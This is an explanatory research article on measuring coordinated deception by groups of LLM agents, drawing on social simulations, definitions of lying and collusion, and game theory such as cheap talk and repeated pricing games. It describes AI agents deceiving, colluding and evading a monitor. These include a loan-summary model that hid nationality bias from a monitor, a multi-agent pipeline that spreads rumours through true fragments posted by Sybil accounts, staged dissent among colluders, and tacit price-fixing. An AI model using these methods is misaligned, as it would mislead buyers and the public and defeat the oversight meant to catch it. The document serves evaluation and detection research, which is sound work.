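# Evaluating coordinated deception by groups of AI agents with social simulations and game theory

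## Language-model agents, simulated societies and games

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a statistically likely continuation. In recent years developers have turned such models into agents by adding software that lets their output send a message, place an order or run code. Several agents can share an environment and divide a job among themselves. They can also mislead somebody together, for instance by backing one another's false claims or by keeping prices high while appearing to compete. To learn when this happens and how much damage it does, researchers have borrowed two tools from the social sciences. The first is social simulation, in which they place many agents in an artificial society and record what follows. They also use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out which behaviour the incentives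 favour.

### What an LLM agent is

An LLM agent is a program in which an LLM repeatedly reads a situation, chooses an action and remembers what happened. The repetition separates it from a chatbot that answers one question and stops. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the loop as planning, acting and observing the outcome, and they count only systems with such a loop as agents. The model itself produces only text. Software around it, which many researchers call a scaffold, turns that text into actions and turns the results back into text for the model.

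The prompt is the input the model receives at one step. It includes the persona, which describes the agent's identity, goals and behaviour. Memory is a record that the software keeps outside the model, since the model on its own retains nothing between calls. The environment allows a list of actions, which may be as short as "praise the product or criticise it" or as open as any sentence in English. *From Language to Action* (2025), a review of agent designs, lists nearly the same parts (profile, memory, planning and action).

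*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) simulates a town of 25 agents using an early ChatGPT model. The persona of one agent, John Lin, is a single paragraph. It describes a pharmacy shopkeeper who likes helping people, knows some of his neighbours better than others, and lives with his wife, Mei, and his son, Eddy, who studies music theory. Before the simulation starts, the software splits this paragraph at its semicolons and stores each piece as a memory.

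One morning Eddy tells John about a composition he is writing for class, and leaves. Mei comes in and asks whether he has gone. The software now has to produce John's reply, and it begins by writing down the new event as a sentence with a time attached. John's full record is too long to put into a prompt, so the software ranks the memories with a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for every simulated hour since the software last retrieved the memory, so it falls to about 89% of its original value after a day and 43% after a week. Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigned when the memory was new (cleaning a room got a 2, asking someone out on a date got an 8). Relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to the present situation. To calculate it, the software converts both texts into lists of numbers and compares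 the lists' directions. It then rescales all three quantities to between 0 and 1 and adds them with equal weight. John's memory of brushing his teeth that morning is recent but trivial and irrelevant to Mei's question. His talk with Eddy is recent and bears directly on her question, so it ranks high and goes into the prompt. The model writes that Eddy has just left and is working on a composition. The software delivers the line to Mei and adds the exchange to both agents' memories before the next time step begins.

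This system would work the same way if John were not a kind man. If a researcher replaced his paragraph with one about a trader who wants to clear faulty stock, the same retrieval would bring up which customers had doubts last time and which colleague had backed the story. Such memory would let an agent keep a deception consistent over days. It would also let several agents keep the same deception consistent, provided each has heard what the others said. These agents can all be separate instances of one specification, each with its own persona and its own record of events. Reid and colleagues count every running instance as an agent.

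Reid and colleagues use words such as "wants", "decides" and "colludes" to describe patterns of behaviour and their effects, without claiming that the underlying process resembles human thought or intention. "Deceives" can be read the same way. An observer can establish that an agent's message left a buyer with a false belief and that the agent gained by it. Most of the experiments do not need to settle whether anything in the model resembles an intention to lie.

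### Simulated societies

A social simulation is a software environment in which many agents interact over time. *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design* (2025) describes the purpose of such simulations as studying how individual decisions and interactions produce collective patterns. The method is much older than language models. In Thomas Schelling's model of housing segregation, residents of two kinds live on a grid, and each follows a rule such as "move to an empty square if fewer than a third of my neighbours are of my kind". After enough moves, the residents tend to end up in blocks of one kind, though the rule doesn't require this. *SocioVerse2* (2026) still uses Schelling's model as a reference case for LLM agents because the results of its rules are well known.

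In a simulation of this older type, the programmer writes every agent's behaviour in advance. With an LLM agent, the model generates the behaviour from a description of the situation. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) illustrates the difference with pedestrians. An older agent took the route that a fixed formula ranked best, while an LLM agent may cut through a park because the weather is nice. This is a large change for the study of deception, because an LLM agent can produce a lie, an excuse or a division of labour that appears nowhere in the code. In the older simulations, the programmer chose both the lies and the victims, so the results could show how a lie spreads but little about how one arises.

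*Too Human to Model* (2025) argues that LLM agents make simulations more realistic but harder to explain, because the link from what single agents do to what the society does becomes unclear. With explicit rules, a researcher knows exactly what the simulation assumes and can vary one assumption at a time, an advantage that *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) stresses. If the researcher changes "a third" to "a half" in Schelling's rule, any difference in the outcome comes from that change. An LLM agent's rule, by contrast, lies somewhere in the model's billions of parameters. Agents running on one model also tend to behave too much alike, whatever their personas state, a problem that *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) calls the "average persona". This could matter a good deal in a simulated market, since near-identical buyers will tend to fall for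 a trick all at once or not at all.

### A game with two reviewers

Game theory starts with incentives. A game has players, and each player has strategies, which are complete plans of action. Each combination of strategies gives every player a payoff, a number representing how good the outcome is for that player.

Suppose two agents, A and B, each review a blender that both know is faulty. Each can honestly report the fault or praise the blender. The review site pays 2 for an honest review, whatever the other agent writes. A buyer purchases the blender only if both agents praise it, and the seller then pays each agent a commission of 3. An agent that praises the blender while the other reports the fault loses its credibility and gets 0. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

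| | B reports honestly | B praises |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports honestly** | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **A praises** | 0, 2 | 3, 3 |

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. If both agents are honest, either agent's payoff falls from 2 to 0 if it alone switches to praise, so mutual honesty is an equilibrium. If both agents praise, either agent's payoff falls from 3 to 2 if it alone switches to honesty, so mutual lying is also an equilibrium. The other two cells are not equilibria, because the agent that praises alone would gain by switching to honesty.

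Which equilibrium the agents reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A believes that B will praise with probability *p*, praising earns A an average of 3*p*, while honesty earns a certain 2, so praising is better only when *p* exceeds two thirds. The lie can hold without malice or any messages between the agents, as long as each has enough reason to expect the other to praise. The table includes only the reviewers' payoffs, so the harm to the buyer with the broken blender has to be measured separately.

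A strategy for a game with many rounds must specify what the player does after every possible sequence of earlier moves. One example is "Praise as long as the other agent praised last time, and otherwise report honestly", which makes an agent's decision to lie depend on whether the other agent lied in the previous round.

### Capability, propensity and effect

People who ask whether AI agents deceive together may mean different things, one of which is whether the agents *can* do it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, define a capability roughly as something that a system would usually succeed at if it tried. To measure this capability, researchers tell the agents to deceive and score how well they do. A high score shows that the agents can deceive together, but a low score is much weaker evidence that they can't, because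 a better prompt might have raised it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests could not generally rule out a harmful capability.

Whether agents *will* deceive together without being asked depends on their propensity, or behavioural tendencies. To measure this, researchers must leave deception out of the instructions, give the agents an ordinary goal and count how often they deceive. It helps if the deception is easy, because failure at a hard task may reflect a lack of skill rather than a lack of inclination. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) used simple tasks to test propensity for this reason. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for observing its behaviour. A questionnaire gives the model a short description and a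 few ready-made answers, while a working agent gets its information from a stream of messages and files and acts through tools.

The relative importance of capability and propensity is disputed. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI systems, grants that a capability for harm is a risk even without the propensity, but argues that it is a risk of a different order because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That seems right for a company that sets up pricing agents in good faith and does not want them to fix prices. It is less reassuring when the person giving the instructions is a fraudster, because fake accounts run by obedient agents can deceive people without the agents having any propensity to deceive.

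The remaining question is how much harm would follow, here called the effect. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that harm depends on outcomes, which depend on a system's surroundings as well as its output. For example, a hundred false reviews deceive nobody if nobody visits the page. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists the assessment of downstream impact separately from the evaluation of systems. An experiment can provide strong evidence about capability and none about effect, so readers of a headline about "lying AI agents" need to know which of these the researchers measured.

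### Three agents and a bad product

Most safety tests examine one agent at a time. A variation on the blender example shows what they can miss. The blender's page now has a third reviewer, and the buyer is more cautious. She starts out thinking that the blender is as likely to be good as bad, believes that a favourable review is twice as likely for a good product as for a bad one, and buys only if she is at least 85% sure that the blender is good. Each independent favourable review doubles her odds, so one review takes her from 1:1 to 2:1 (67%), two take her to 4:1 (80%), and three to 8:1 (89%).

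A tester now presents each reviewing agent to this buyer alone. Even if the agent praises the blender, she stops at 67% and doesn't buy, so all three tests find no harm. When the same three agents post their reviews together, she buys because she mistakenly treats the reviews as independent. If two of the agents merely repeated the first, the three reviews provide only as much evidence as one, and she should have stayed at 67%. Tests of single agents can't detect faked agreement among strangers, because no agent can produce it alone.

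Testing an agent individually can also hide its propensity to deceive. In the game with two reviewers, praise had no payoff when the partner was honest and the highest payoff when the partner lied. If the tester always supplies an honest partner, an agent that follows its payoffs will behave honestly. An agent may also write nothing false. The statement "Two other reviewers recommend it" can be true, and whether it misleads depends on how those reviewers reached their view.

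*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that organisations test the assembled system over many rounds, because Reid and colleagues expect some failures to take time to emerge and grow. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) likewise counts collusion among the dynamics that evaluations of single agents cannot predict. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs pairs of agents that are unsafe together even though each agent is safe on every input. This proves that safe agents do not guarantee a safe system, but it does not show how common such pairs are among agents that people actually build, which can only be found by running the agents together.

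### What each method lacks

Running the agents together takes many runs. Three reviewers with two choices each produce 8 combinations of behaviour, and twenty reviewers produce more than a million. Reid and colleagues add that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes on different runs, so each case needs repeating. Game theory can reduce the number of cases. If the twenty reviewers are interchangeable, only the number who praise matters, which leaves 21 cases. An analyst can also change a payoff on paper and see immediately whether the agents still have an incentive to keep up the lie, taking into account every strategy in the game, including those no agent has yet tried.

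In a game-theoretic model, however, someone has to specify the strategies and payoffs first. The table for the blender assumes that two favourable reviews convince the buyer and that an agent that lies alone loses its credibility. It doesn't distinguish a convincing lie from a clumsy one, or allow for a third option that an agent thinks of partway through. A simulation can include both, because the agents write actual reviews and a simulated buyer responds to them. It can also measure *p*, the share of occasions on which a given model with a given persona praises the blender, for comparison with the two-thirds threshold above which lying has the higher expected payoff. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) called for open-ended simulations, specific tests for collusion and manipulation, and studies of how well each matches real deployments.

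The game can also help explain a simulation's results. If both agents end up praising the blender, they may have done it for the commission, or because the wording of their personas made them overly enthusiastic reviewers. The transcript alone may not show which. In the game, cutting the commission from 3 to 1 makes honesty the better choice for each agent whatever the other does, so evaluators can make that change and run the simulation again. If the agents still praise the blender, the commission was probably not the reason.

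## What counts as coordinated deception

Researchers who define deception or coordination differently will count different things as coordinated deception in the same transcript. For example, a reviewer could mislead the person buying the blender using only true statements, and three reviewers could post the same praise without having agreed to do so.

### Lies, true statements and silence

The most widely accepted definition of lying, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has four conditions. The speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement doesn't actually have to be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, which he believes is untrue, but the comrade turns out to be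 there. Under this definition the prisoner lied, even though he didn't deceive anyone about where the man was.

Deceiving, unlike lying, has to succeed, so somebody must end up with a false belief. On the other hand, it requires no false statement, and in fact no statement at all. Someone who packs a bag as though leaving on holiday, in order to catch a thief, deceives the thief without a word. Suppose that a reviewing agent has information that the blender is faulty, and that the buyer comes away believing it is sound:

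| What the agent does | Is it a lie? | Is it deception? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes "It works perfectly" | Yes | Yes |
| Writes "Nobody has returned one so far", when the first deliveries arrive tomorrow | No, the statement is true | Yes |
| Writes "Hard to fault at this price, though every kitchen is different" | Usually not, since it commits to so little | Yes |
| Leaves the fault out of a review that should list faults | No | Yes, if the omission led her to think there were none |

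Philosophers call the second move a palter. The third is equivocation, which *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) describes as vague or hedged speech that leaves room for denial. The category comes from interpersonal deception theory in psychology, which also includes falsification and concealment.

Silence is the most disputed of the four. Some philosophers count it as deception to keep a person from learning something true. Others reply that ignorance differs from error, since not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. The second view is easier to apply in an experiment, because a researcher can ask the simulated buyer what she believes and compare her answer with that of a buyer who saw a full review. However, the researcher has to look for silence, because a program that classifies messages one by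 one will miss an agent that planned to say nothing. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026) mapped 50 benchmarks and found that they concentrate on fabrication and give omission much less coverage.

### Does a language model intend anything?

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) defines deception by an AI agent as intentionally causing another agent to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not share. This excludes honest mistakes, since an agent that repeats a forged test result in good faith has the same false belief as the buyer. The definition does cover an agent that has no belief either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who has no belief about the condition of a bridge and convinces a woman that it is safe, when it is in fact unsafe. An LLM agent that praises a blender with no information on whether it works may be in much the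 same position.

The word "intentionally" is the hardest part of the definition to apply. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that labelling a transcript as strategic deception requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals, and that for current models there may be no fact that settles such claims. They borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining opens doors. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to conclude.

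It is often unclear where a model belongs on this scale. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second instance of the same model, which made the decision. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have been hiding something from the monitor or may just have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some people.

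A model's beliefs are also hard to establish. When Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. When they gave it the role of a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, asking it to stop role-playing almost always worked. They suggest that the Qwen prompt changed what the model believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was a mistake rather than a lie, even though Gemini gives a different name in other conversations.

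One response to these difficulties is to vary what the target knows. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. A researcher could tell the reviewing agent that the buyer has already read a laboratory report on the blender's fault. An agent that praises the blender to influence what the buyer believes should then stop or change its story, while one with a fixed habit of praise would carry on. If the model's written reasoning states a plan to mislead, the label of deception is fairly safe. The absence of such a plan proves little, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. Smith and colleagues consider such methods valuable but insufficient on their own.

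*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of examples and risks, avoids the problem by inferring deception from consequences. It counts an agent's behaviour as deception if the behaviour consistently gives others false beliefs and this serves the agent's goals. Its example comes from *Hoodwinked*, a game in which one agent secretly kills the others. The killer often wrote lines such as "It's so sad to see that Billy has died." Nothing in that sentence is false, but such lines made players who hadn't witnessed the murder less likely to identify the killer.

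Judging deception by its consequences is good enough for measuring harm to a buyer, but developers have more reason to care about what went on inside the model. Smith and colleagues point out that developers can measure a habit such as flattery and train it away, whereas a model that plans around its overseers might also defeat the measurement. A workable middle course for experiments on groups is to define deception as causing another party to hold a false belief in order to gain from it, and to require some evidence that the behaviour was aimed at that gain. The evidence would be that the behaviour becomes rarer when the false belief no longer brings a gain, as with the cut in the reviewers' commission.

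The definition applies whether or not anyone asked for the deception. Instructed deception is what the prompt or assigned role calls for. Emergent deception arises without such an instruction, such as when an agent told only to write useful reviews starts hiding faults. Only emergent deception is good evidence of a propensity to deceive.

### Coordination, collusion and swarms

Deception is coordinated when agents deceive to serve a shared aim and each does its part because of what the others do or because of a common plan.

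Collusion often overlaps with coordinated deception but is a different category. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines collusion as two or more agents secretly coordinating in ways that depart from the system designer's rules, to their own benefit and at others' expense. Honest reviewers who divide a catalogue among themselves coordinate without colluding. Two pricing agents that jointly keep prices high are colluding, but every price they post is real, and they deceive a buyer only if she thinks they are competing. Partners who bluff together in a game that allows bluffing are coordinating a deception, but they are not colluding, because they keep to the rules.

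Ren and colleagues divide coordination into explicit and tacit. Explicit coordination uses direct messages or a central controller. Tacit coordination comes from shared incentives or from agents adapting to one another's behaviour, as when both blender reviewers praise the product because each expects the other to. Ren and colleagues built two versions of their software. In one, a leader hands out tasks. In the other, which has no leader, each agent can see which posts its fellow malicious agents wrote or reacted to and decides whether to join in. Coordination in the leaderless version is only partly tacit, because the agents can also share what they have learned within the group. Agents might also communicate through hidden channels, such as messages encoded in harmless-looking text, but neither coordination nor collusion requires this.

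In public debate the word "swarm" often stands for all of this. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy forum for the journal *Science*, give it a narrower meaning. A malicious AI swarm is a set of AI-controlled agents that

- keeps persistent identities and memory,
- coordinates toward shared objectives while varying its tone and content,
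- adapts in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to human responses,
- operates with minimal human oversight, and
- can deploy across platforms.

The older form of manipulation, which platforms call coordinated inauthentic behaviour, relied on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts. Three agents that promote a blender on one site for an afternoon may be coordinating a deception, but they fall well short of a swarm. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) treats the features of a swarm as matters of degree, which seems sensible because "minimal" oversight has no natural cut-off.

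The five features don't include falsehood. A swarm could post only accurate statistics and still deceive readers who mistake a thousand accounts run by one operator for a thousand citizens.

### An impostor playing its part

In the game *Among Us*, most players are crewmates who complete tasks, and a few are impostors who try to eliminate the crewmates without being caught. Milkowski and Weninger had LLM agents play 1,100 text-based games of it. They describe the agents' deception as arising from their goals, without explicit instruction. But the role gives an impostor a goal it can hardly reach honestly, so its deception belongs with instructed deception.

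An impostor can deceive the crewmate agents even though it is playing an assigned role. Smith and colleagues raise a doubt about whether models that play deceptive characters are really deceiving anyone, since an actor who speaks a false line on stage isn't lying if he doesn't intend the audience to believe it. The researcher, who assigned the roles, has no false belief about who the impostor is. But the crewmates don't know the roles, and if a vague answer from the impostor leads them to eject an innocent player, they have acted on a false belief that benefited the impostor. Such deception within the game is evidence of what the model can do when its role requires it. Milkowski and Weninger found that impostors mostly equivocated and seldom told outright lies, so a researcher who counted only false statements would have missed most of the deception.

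A single impostor has nobody to coordinate with. Two impostors who both deny the killing may each do so only for their own benefit. They coordinate if one supports the other's alibi because the other gave it.

### False beliefs from true fragments

The clearest demonstration of deception without false statements comes from Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*. They define the problem by two conditions. Every fragment of evidence must be true when taken alone. Taken together, the fragments must make a fabricated account more credible to the victim than the real one:

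P(fabricated account | fragments) > P(real account | fragments)

Hu and colleagues divided the work of building such a set of fragments among several agents. A Writer uses true material to draft a narrative that favours the target rumour. An Editor cuts the draft into posts and orders them so that readers will infer connections between them. A Director plays the victim, rejects anything untrue and sends back unconvincing drafts. Several accounts controlled by the attacker, known as Sybil accounts, then publish the posts as if they came from unrelated people.

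The material came from tweets about six real news events, including the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. One target rumour was that a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, was the attack's first victim. The posts placed him at the scene near the start and later reported his death, but none gave the order of the deaths. The victim agent still concluded that he had died first. Across 14 models, victim agents accepted the target rumour in 74.4% of cases with proprietary models and 70.6% with open-weight models.

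For the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, the full team reached 77.0%, compared with 26.8% for a single agent. The single agent worked from one prompt, while the team drafted, criticised and revised, so the gap reflects both the number of agents and the extra rounds of work. Removing only the Director's debate lowered the score by 13.5 percentage points, and removing the Editor lowered it by 7.3.

Two of the paper's labels seem too broad. Hu and colleagues call the victims "implicit colluders" once they pass the rumour on. But a victim believes what it passes on, so it is not deceiving anyone under the definition of Ward and co-authors. It also keeps no secret and gains nothing, so it is not colluding as Ren and colleagues define it. "Relay" would be a better word. The targets also include rumours that were only unverified, some of which may have been true. It would be safer to say that the experiments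 measured unsupported acceptance, a term that *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, uses when an agent accepts more than the evidence established.

The later paper also shows why an evaluator can't identify a palter from a change in the victim's belief. Hu and colleagues built artificial worlds in which they knew every fact. They wrote some narratives that established their conclusions and others that only hinted at them. The models' responses to individual posts followed similar patterns for both kinds of narrative. Good evidence and a misleading hint can each change a reader's belief, so an evaluator has to check whether the fragments support the conclusion.

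### Identical copies and silent accounts

In the same experiments, five instances of one model read each feed without contact with one another and reported what they concluded. When Hu and colleagues accepted a rumour only if most of the five endorsed it, the acceptance rate was still between 59.6% and 75.0%, depending on the group of models. Because the instances shared a model and a feed, they made the same mistake for the same reason, and their agreement only looked like confirmation.

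These five agents did not coordinate, since each would have written the same report if the other four had never run. But the harm to the person reading the reports is much the same as from a conspiracy, because she treats them as independent, as the blender buyer did. Identical copies can therefore produce the effect of coordinated deception without any coordination or deceiver. Banning messages between agents would not prevent this. Using different models might help, though most of the models in these experiments were open to the same trick.

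Accounts that only amplify posts pose the reverse problem, since they may be coordinated and yet claim nothing. A "like" is hardly a statement, so it can't be a lie, but it can still deceive, just as a civilian can mislead people by wearing a police uniform. Schroeder and colleagues describe how swarms could like posts to make a narrative appear widely supported. People would then falsely believe that many independent people approve. Checking the post won't expose this deception, because the post itself may be accurate.

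### A test for coordination

Similarity is a poor guide to coordination. According to Schroeder and colleagues, existing detectors generally look for accounts whose activity is too alike to be independent. Such a detector would flag unconnected copies of one model and could miss a swarm that varies its tone and timing.

The definition of coordination suggests a better test, which is to stop the agents from learning about one another. Agents whose actions depend on one another should then act differently, while agents that merely share a model, a prompt and a feed should act as before, because those common causes remain.

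Suppose two reviewing agents each praise faulty products in 60% of runs. If their choices were independent, both would praise the same product in 36% of runs (0.6 × 0.6), but a researcher observes 55%. The excess could come from the agents responding to each other's reviews, or from a few product descriptions that fool both of them. To find out which, she repeats the runs with the same personas, goals and products, but hides each agent's reviews from the other. If the joint figure stays near 55%, the descriptions explain it. If it falls to about 36%, the agents had been responding to each other. She should also look for coordination between agents that behave differently, because a team may divide its work, with one agent praising a blender while the other attacks a competing brand.

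There are two links to remove, observation and recognition. An agent that no longer sees its partners' posts may behave differently only because it has fewer popular posts to follow, as any user might. A cleaner test leaves every post in place and scrambles the markers by which agents recognise members of their group. The leaderless agents of Ren and colleagues use such markers, so their simulation would suit this test well. If the agents then support their partners' posts no more than strangers' equally popular ones, their earlier preference for partners' posts depended on recognition.

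The test can miss coordination that took place earlier. The Sybil accounts in *Lying with Truths* publish what they receive, so blinding them to one another would change nothing, because the plan came from the Writer, the Editor and the Director. An investigator would have to separate the accounts at that earlier stage, for example by having a different writer prepare each account's posts without seeing the rest. Agents that learned a joint routine in training could also carry it out without seeing one another, and agents might recognise one another by writing style after the markers are removed. A change in behaviour is therefore stronger evidence of coordination than no change is evidence against it.

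A positive result doesn't show deception either. The honest reviewers who divide a catalogue among themselves, or the members of a genuine grassroots campaign, would also behave differently if they could no longer see what the others were doing. The false belief and the gain need separate evidence. The test also requires control over what the agents see, which a researcher has in a simulation. A platform dealing with unknown accounts can hide posts from them, but it can't block communication that runs through the operator's own computers.

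## When joint deception pays, according to game theory

A group of agents profits from a deception only if the target believes the story and the group's members keep telling it. A group that posts fake reviews, for example, can fail because buyers ignore the reviews or because a reviewer gains more by exposing its partners than by backing them. Economists worked out conditions for both belief and loyalty long before LLM agents existed, and most of the derivations take only a few lines of algebra.

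### Why anyone believes costless words

Agents mostly deceive with words, which take almost no effort to produce. Economists call messages "cheap talk" when they don't bind the sender and affect payoffs only through what the listener does next. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave the standard model. A sender has information that a receiver lacks and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

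Suppose a blender's quality *t* is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. A reviewing agent knows *t*, but the buyer doesn't and must choose a price *y*. She wants to pay exactly what the blender is worth, so her loss is (*y* − *t*)². The reviewer earns a commission, so it wants her to pay slightly more, and its loss is (*y* − *t* − β)², where β is its bias. The buyer knows β. Both agree that a better blender deserves a higher price.

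A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works through this case. Complete honesty can't be an equilibrium. If the buyer took every report at face value, the reviewer would report *t* + β to get the price it wants, and a buyer who foresaw this would stop trusting the reports. There is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the reviewer's message is unrelated to quality and the buyer ignores it and pays 0.5. Neither side can gain by changing strategy alone, because the message tells the buyer nothing about quality and has no effect on what she pays.

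Between these extremes, the reviewer can credibly send a coarse message. Let it write "low" if the quality is below some cut-off *c* and "high" otherwise. The buyer responds with the average quality in each range, which is *c*/2 after "low" and (1 + *c*)/2 after "high". A reviewer whose blender is exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between the two words, so the price it wants has to lie halfway between the two prices it can get:

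*c* + β = ½ × [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2], which gives *c* = ½ − 2β

With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3 and the buyer pays either 0.15 or 0.65. A reviewer whose blender has quality 0.29 would like her to pay 0.39. It can exaggerate only by writing "high", but 0.65 is further from 0.39 than 0.15 is, so it writes "low". When the bias reaches 0.25, the cut-off falls to zero and only babbling is left.

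A less biased reviewer can use more distinct messages. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, derives the condition for *p* distinct messages, which amounts to 2β*p*(*p* − 1) < 1. A bias β of 0.1 allows two messages, 0.05 allows three and 0.01 allows seven. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.

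The literal meaning of the words doesn't matter here. Dean remarks that the sender could just as well use the names of football teams. Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019) shows that the messages of any informative cheap-talk equilibrium can be relabeled so that the sender always lies, without changing what the receiver does. If every reviewer calls an average blender "superb" and every buyer knows this, the reviewers are lying but deceive nobody. Eilat and Neeman (2023) conclude that deception can arguably be judged only against what the receiver expects in equilibrium.

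Sobel points out that a receiver who understands the game can still be deceived when the sender has information that the receiver lacks. For example, a poker player may know that her opponent bluffs one hand in five but not know which hands are bluffs.

Talk that doesn't itself affect payoffs is most believable between parties who want the same thing, including partners in a deception. Dean's example is a village in which a hunt succeeds only if everybody joins. The same mathematics applies to three reviewing agents whose false story works only if all three tell it. Success is worth 1 to each agent. Each also faces a private penalty for telling the story, such as a risk to its reputation, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.25.

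If the agents can't communicate, none of them will join the lie. An agent with a cost above 1 won't join, so each joins with a probability of at most 0.8, and the chance that both of the others join is at most 0.64. An agent with a cost above 0.64 should therefore stay out too, which lowers that maximum to 0.26. Repeating this reasoning brings the chance down to zero. If each agent can first announce "yes" or "no" at no cost, there is an equilibrium in which each says yes if its cost is below 1 and tells the story only if all three said yes. This happens in 0.8³ = 51% of cases. The equilibrium would fail if an agent stood to gain from saying yes and then letting the others tell the story without it.

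### False corroboration

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that an unknown blender outlasts the leading brand. An honest witness says that it does with probability 0.8 if this is true and 0.4 if it is false. Each independent claim therefore doubles the buyer's odds, and three claims raise them from 1:4 to 2:1, or a 67% chance.

Now suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that all three witnesses are colluders, who make the claim whether or not it is true. She has to average over both possibilities:

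P(three claims | true) = 0.9 × 0.8³ + 0.1 = 0.561

P(three claims | false) = 0.9 × 0.4³ + 0.1 = 0.158

Now that she suspects collusion, three claims are only 3.6 times as likely if the blender is good as if it is bad, instead of 8 times, and her belief that it is good rises to just 47%. Her suspicion also hurts honest reviewers. If she buys only when she is more than half sure, three honest reviewers can no longer persuade her, as they could have before she suspected collusion.

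Her 47% is correct on average. After she has heard three claims, there is a 42% chance that she is facing colluders. If she is, she has learned nothing and the claim is still 20% likely to be true. If the witnesses are honest, it is 67% likely, and the weighted average is 47%. But when she does face colluders, she believes the claim is 47% likely when only 20% is warranted. The colluders raised her belief even though she reasoned correctly, and Sobel says this kind of deception can survive in equilibrium.

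It would be natural to think that a bigger group of colluders does better. Against this buyer it does so only up to a point:

| Unanimous claims | Belief if she rules out collusion | Belief if she gives collusion a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 31% |
| 2 | 50% | 41% |
| 3 | 67% | 47% |
| 4 | 80% | 49% |
| 5 | 89% | 47% |
| 10 | over 99% | 33% |
| 20 | over 99% | 22% |

Honest witnesses disagree often enough that ten of them would all confirm a true claim only about 11% of the time, so when ten witnesses agree, collusion becomes the likelier explanation. The best group size for colluders is four, but no number of unanimous colluders can raise this buyer's confidence above 50%. The trusting buyer in the middle column gets more confident with every new account.

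A cleverer group would stage some disagreement. If the buyer expects colluders always to make the claim, a single denial convinces her that the witnesses are honest. An honest witness denies the claim with probability 0.2 if it is true and 0.6 if it is false, so a denial cuts her odds that it is true to a third of what they were. After four claims and one denial, she thinks the claim is 57% likely to be true, which is enough for a sale. The trick works only until she learns to expect it, because a lone dissenter then reassures her much less. A simulation whose buyers never adapt will therefore tend to overstate how long the trick stays profitable.

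### Keeping the members in line

Agents with different owners can each gain by letting the others down. Suppose that two pricing agents keep their prices high while their owners advertise fierce competition. In each round they get the following payoffs, with A's first:

| | B keeps the price high | B undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the price high** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A undercuts** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

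If they meet only once, undercutting is better for each agent whatever the other does. If they keep meeting, each can follow the rule "keep the price high until the other undercuts, then undercut forever". Whether the threat works depends on the discount factor δ, the value of a payoff next round relative to the same payoff now. One can also read δ as the probability that there will be a next round. An agent compares two streams of payoffs:

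Keep the price high: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

Undercut now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

The first is at least as large as the second when

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The numerator is what an agent gains by cheating in the current round, and the denominator is that gain plus what the agent then loses in each later round. If δ is the chance of another round, a value of 0.5 means the agents expect to meet only twice in total, so the condition is not very demanding.

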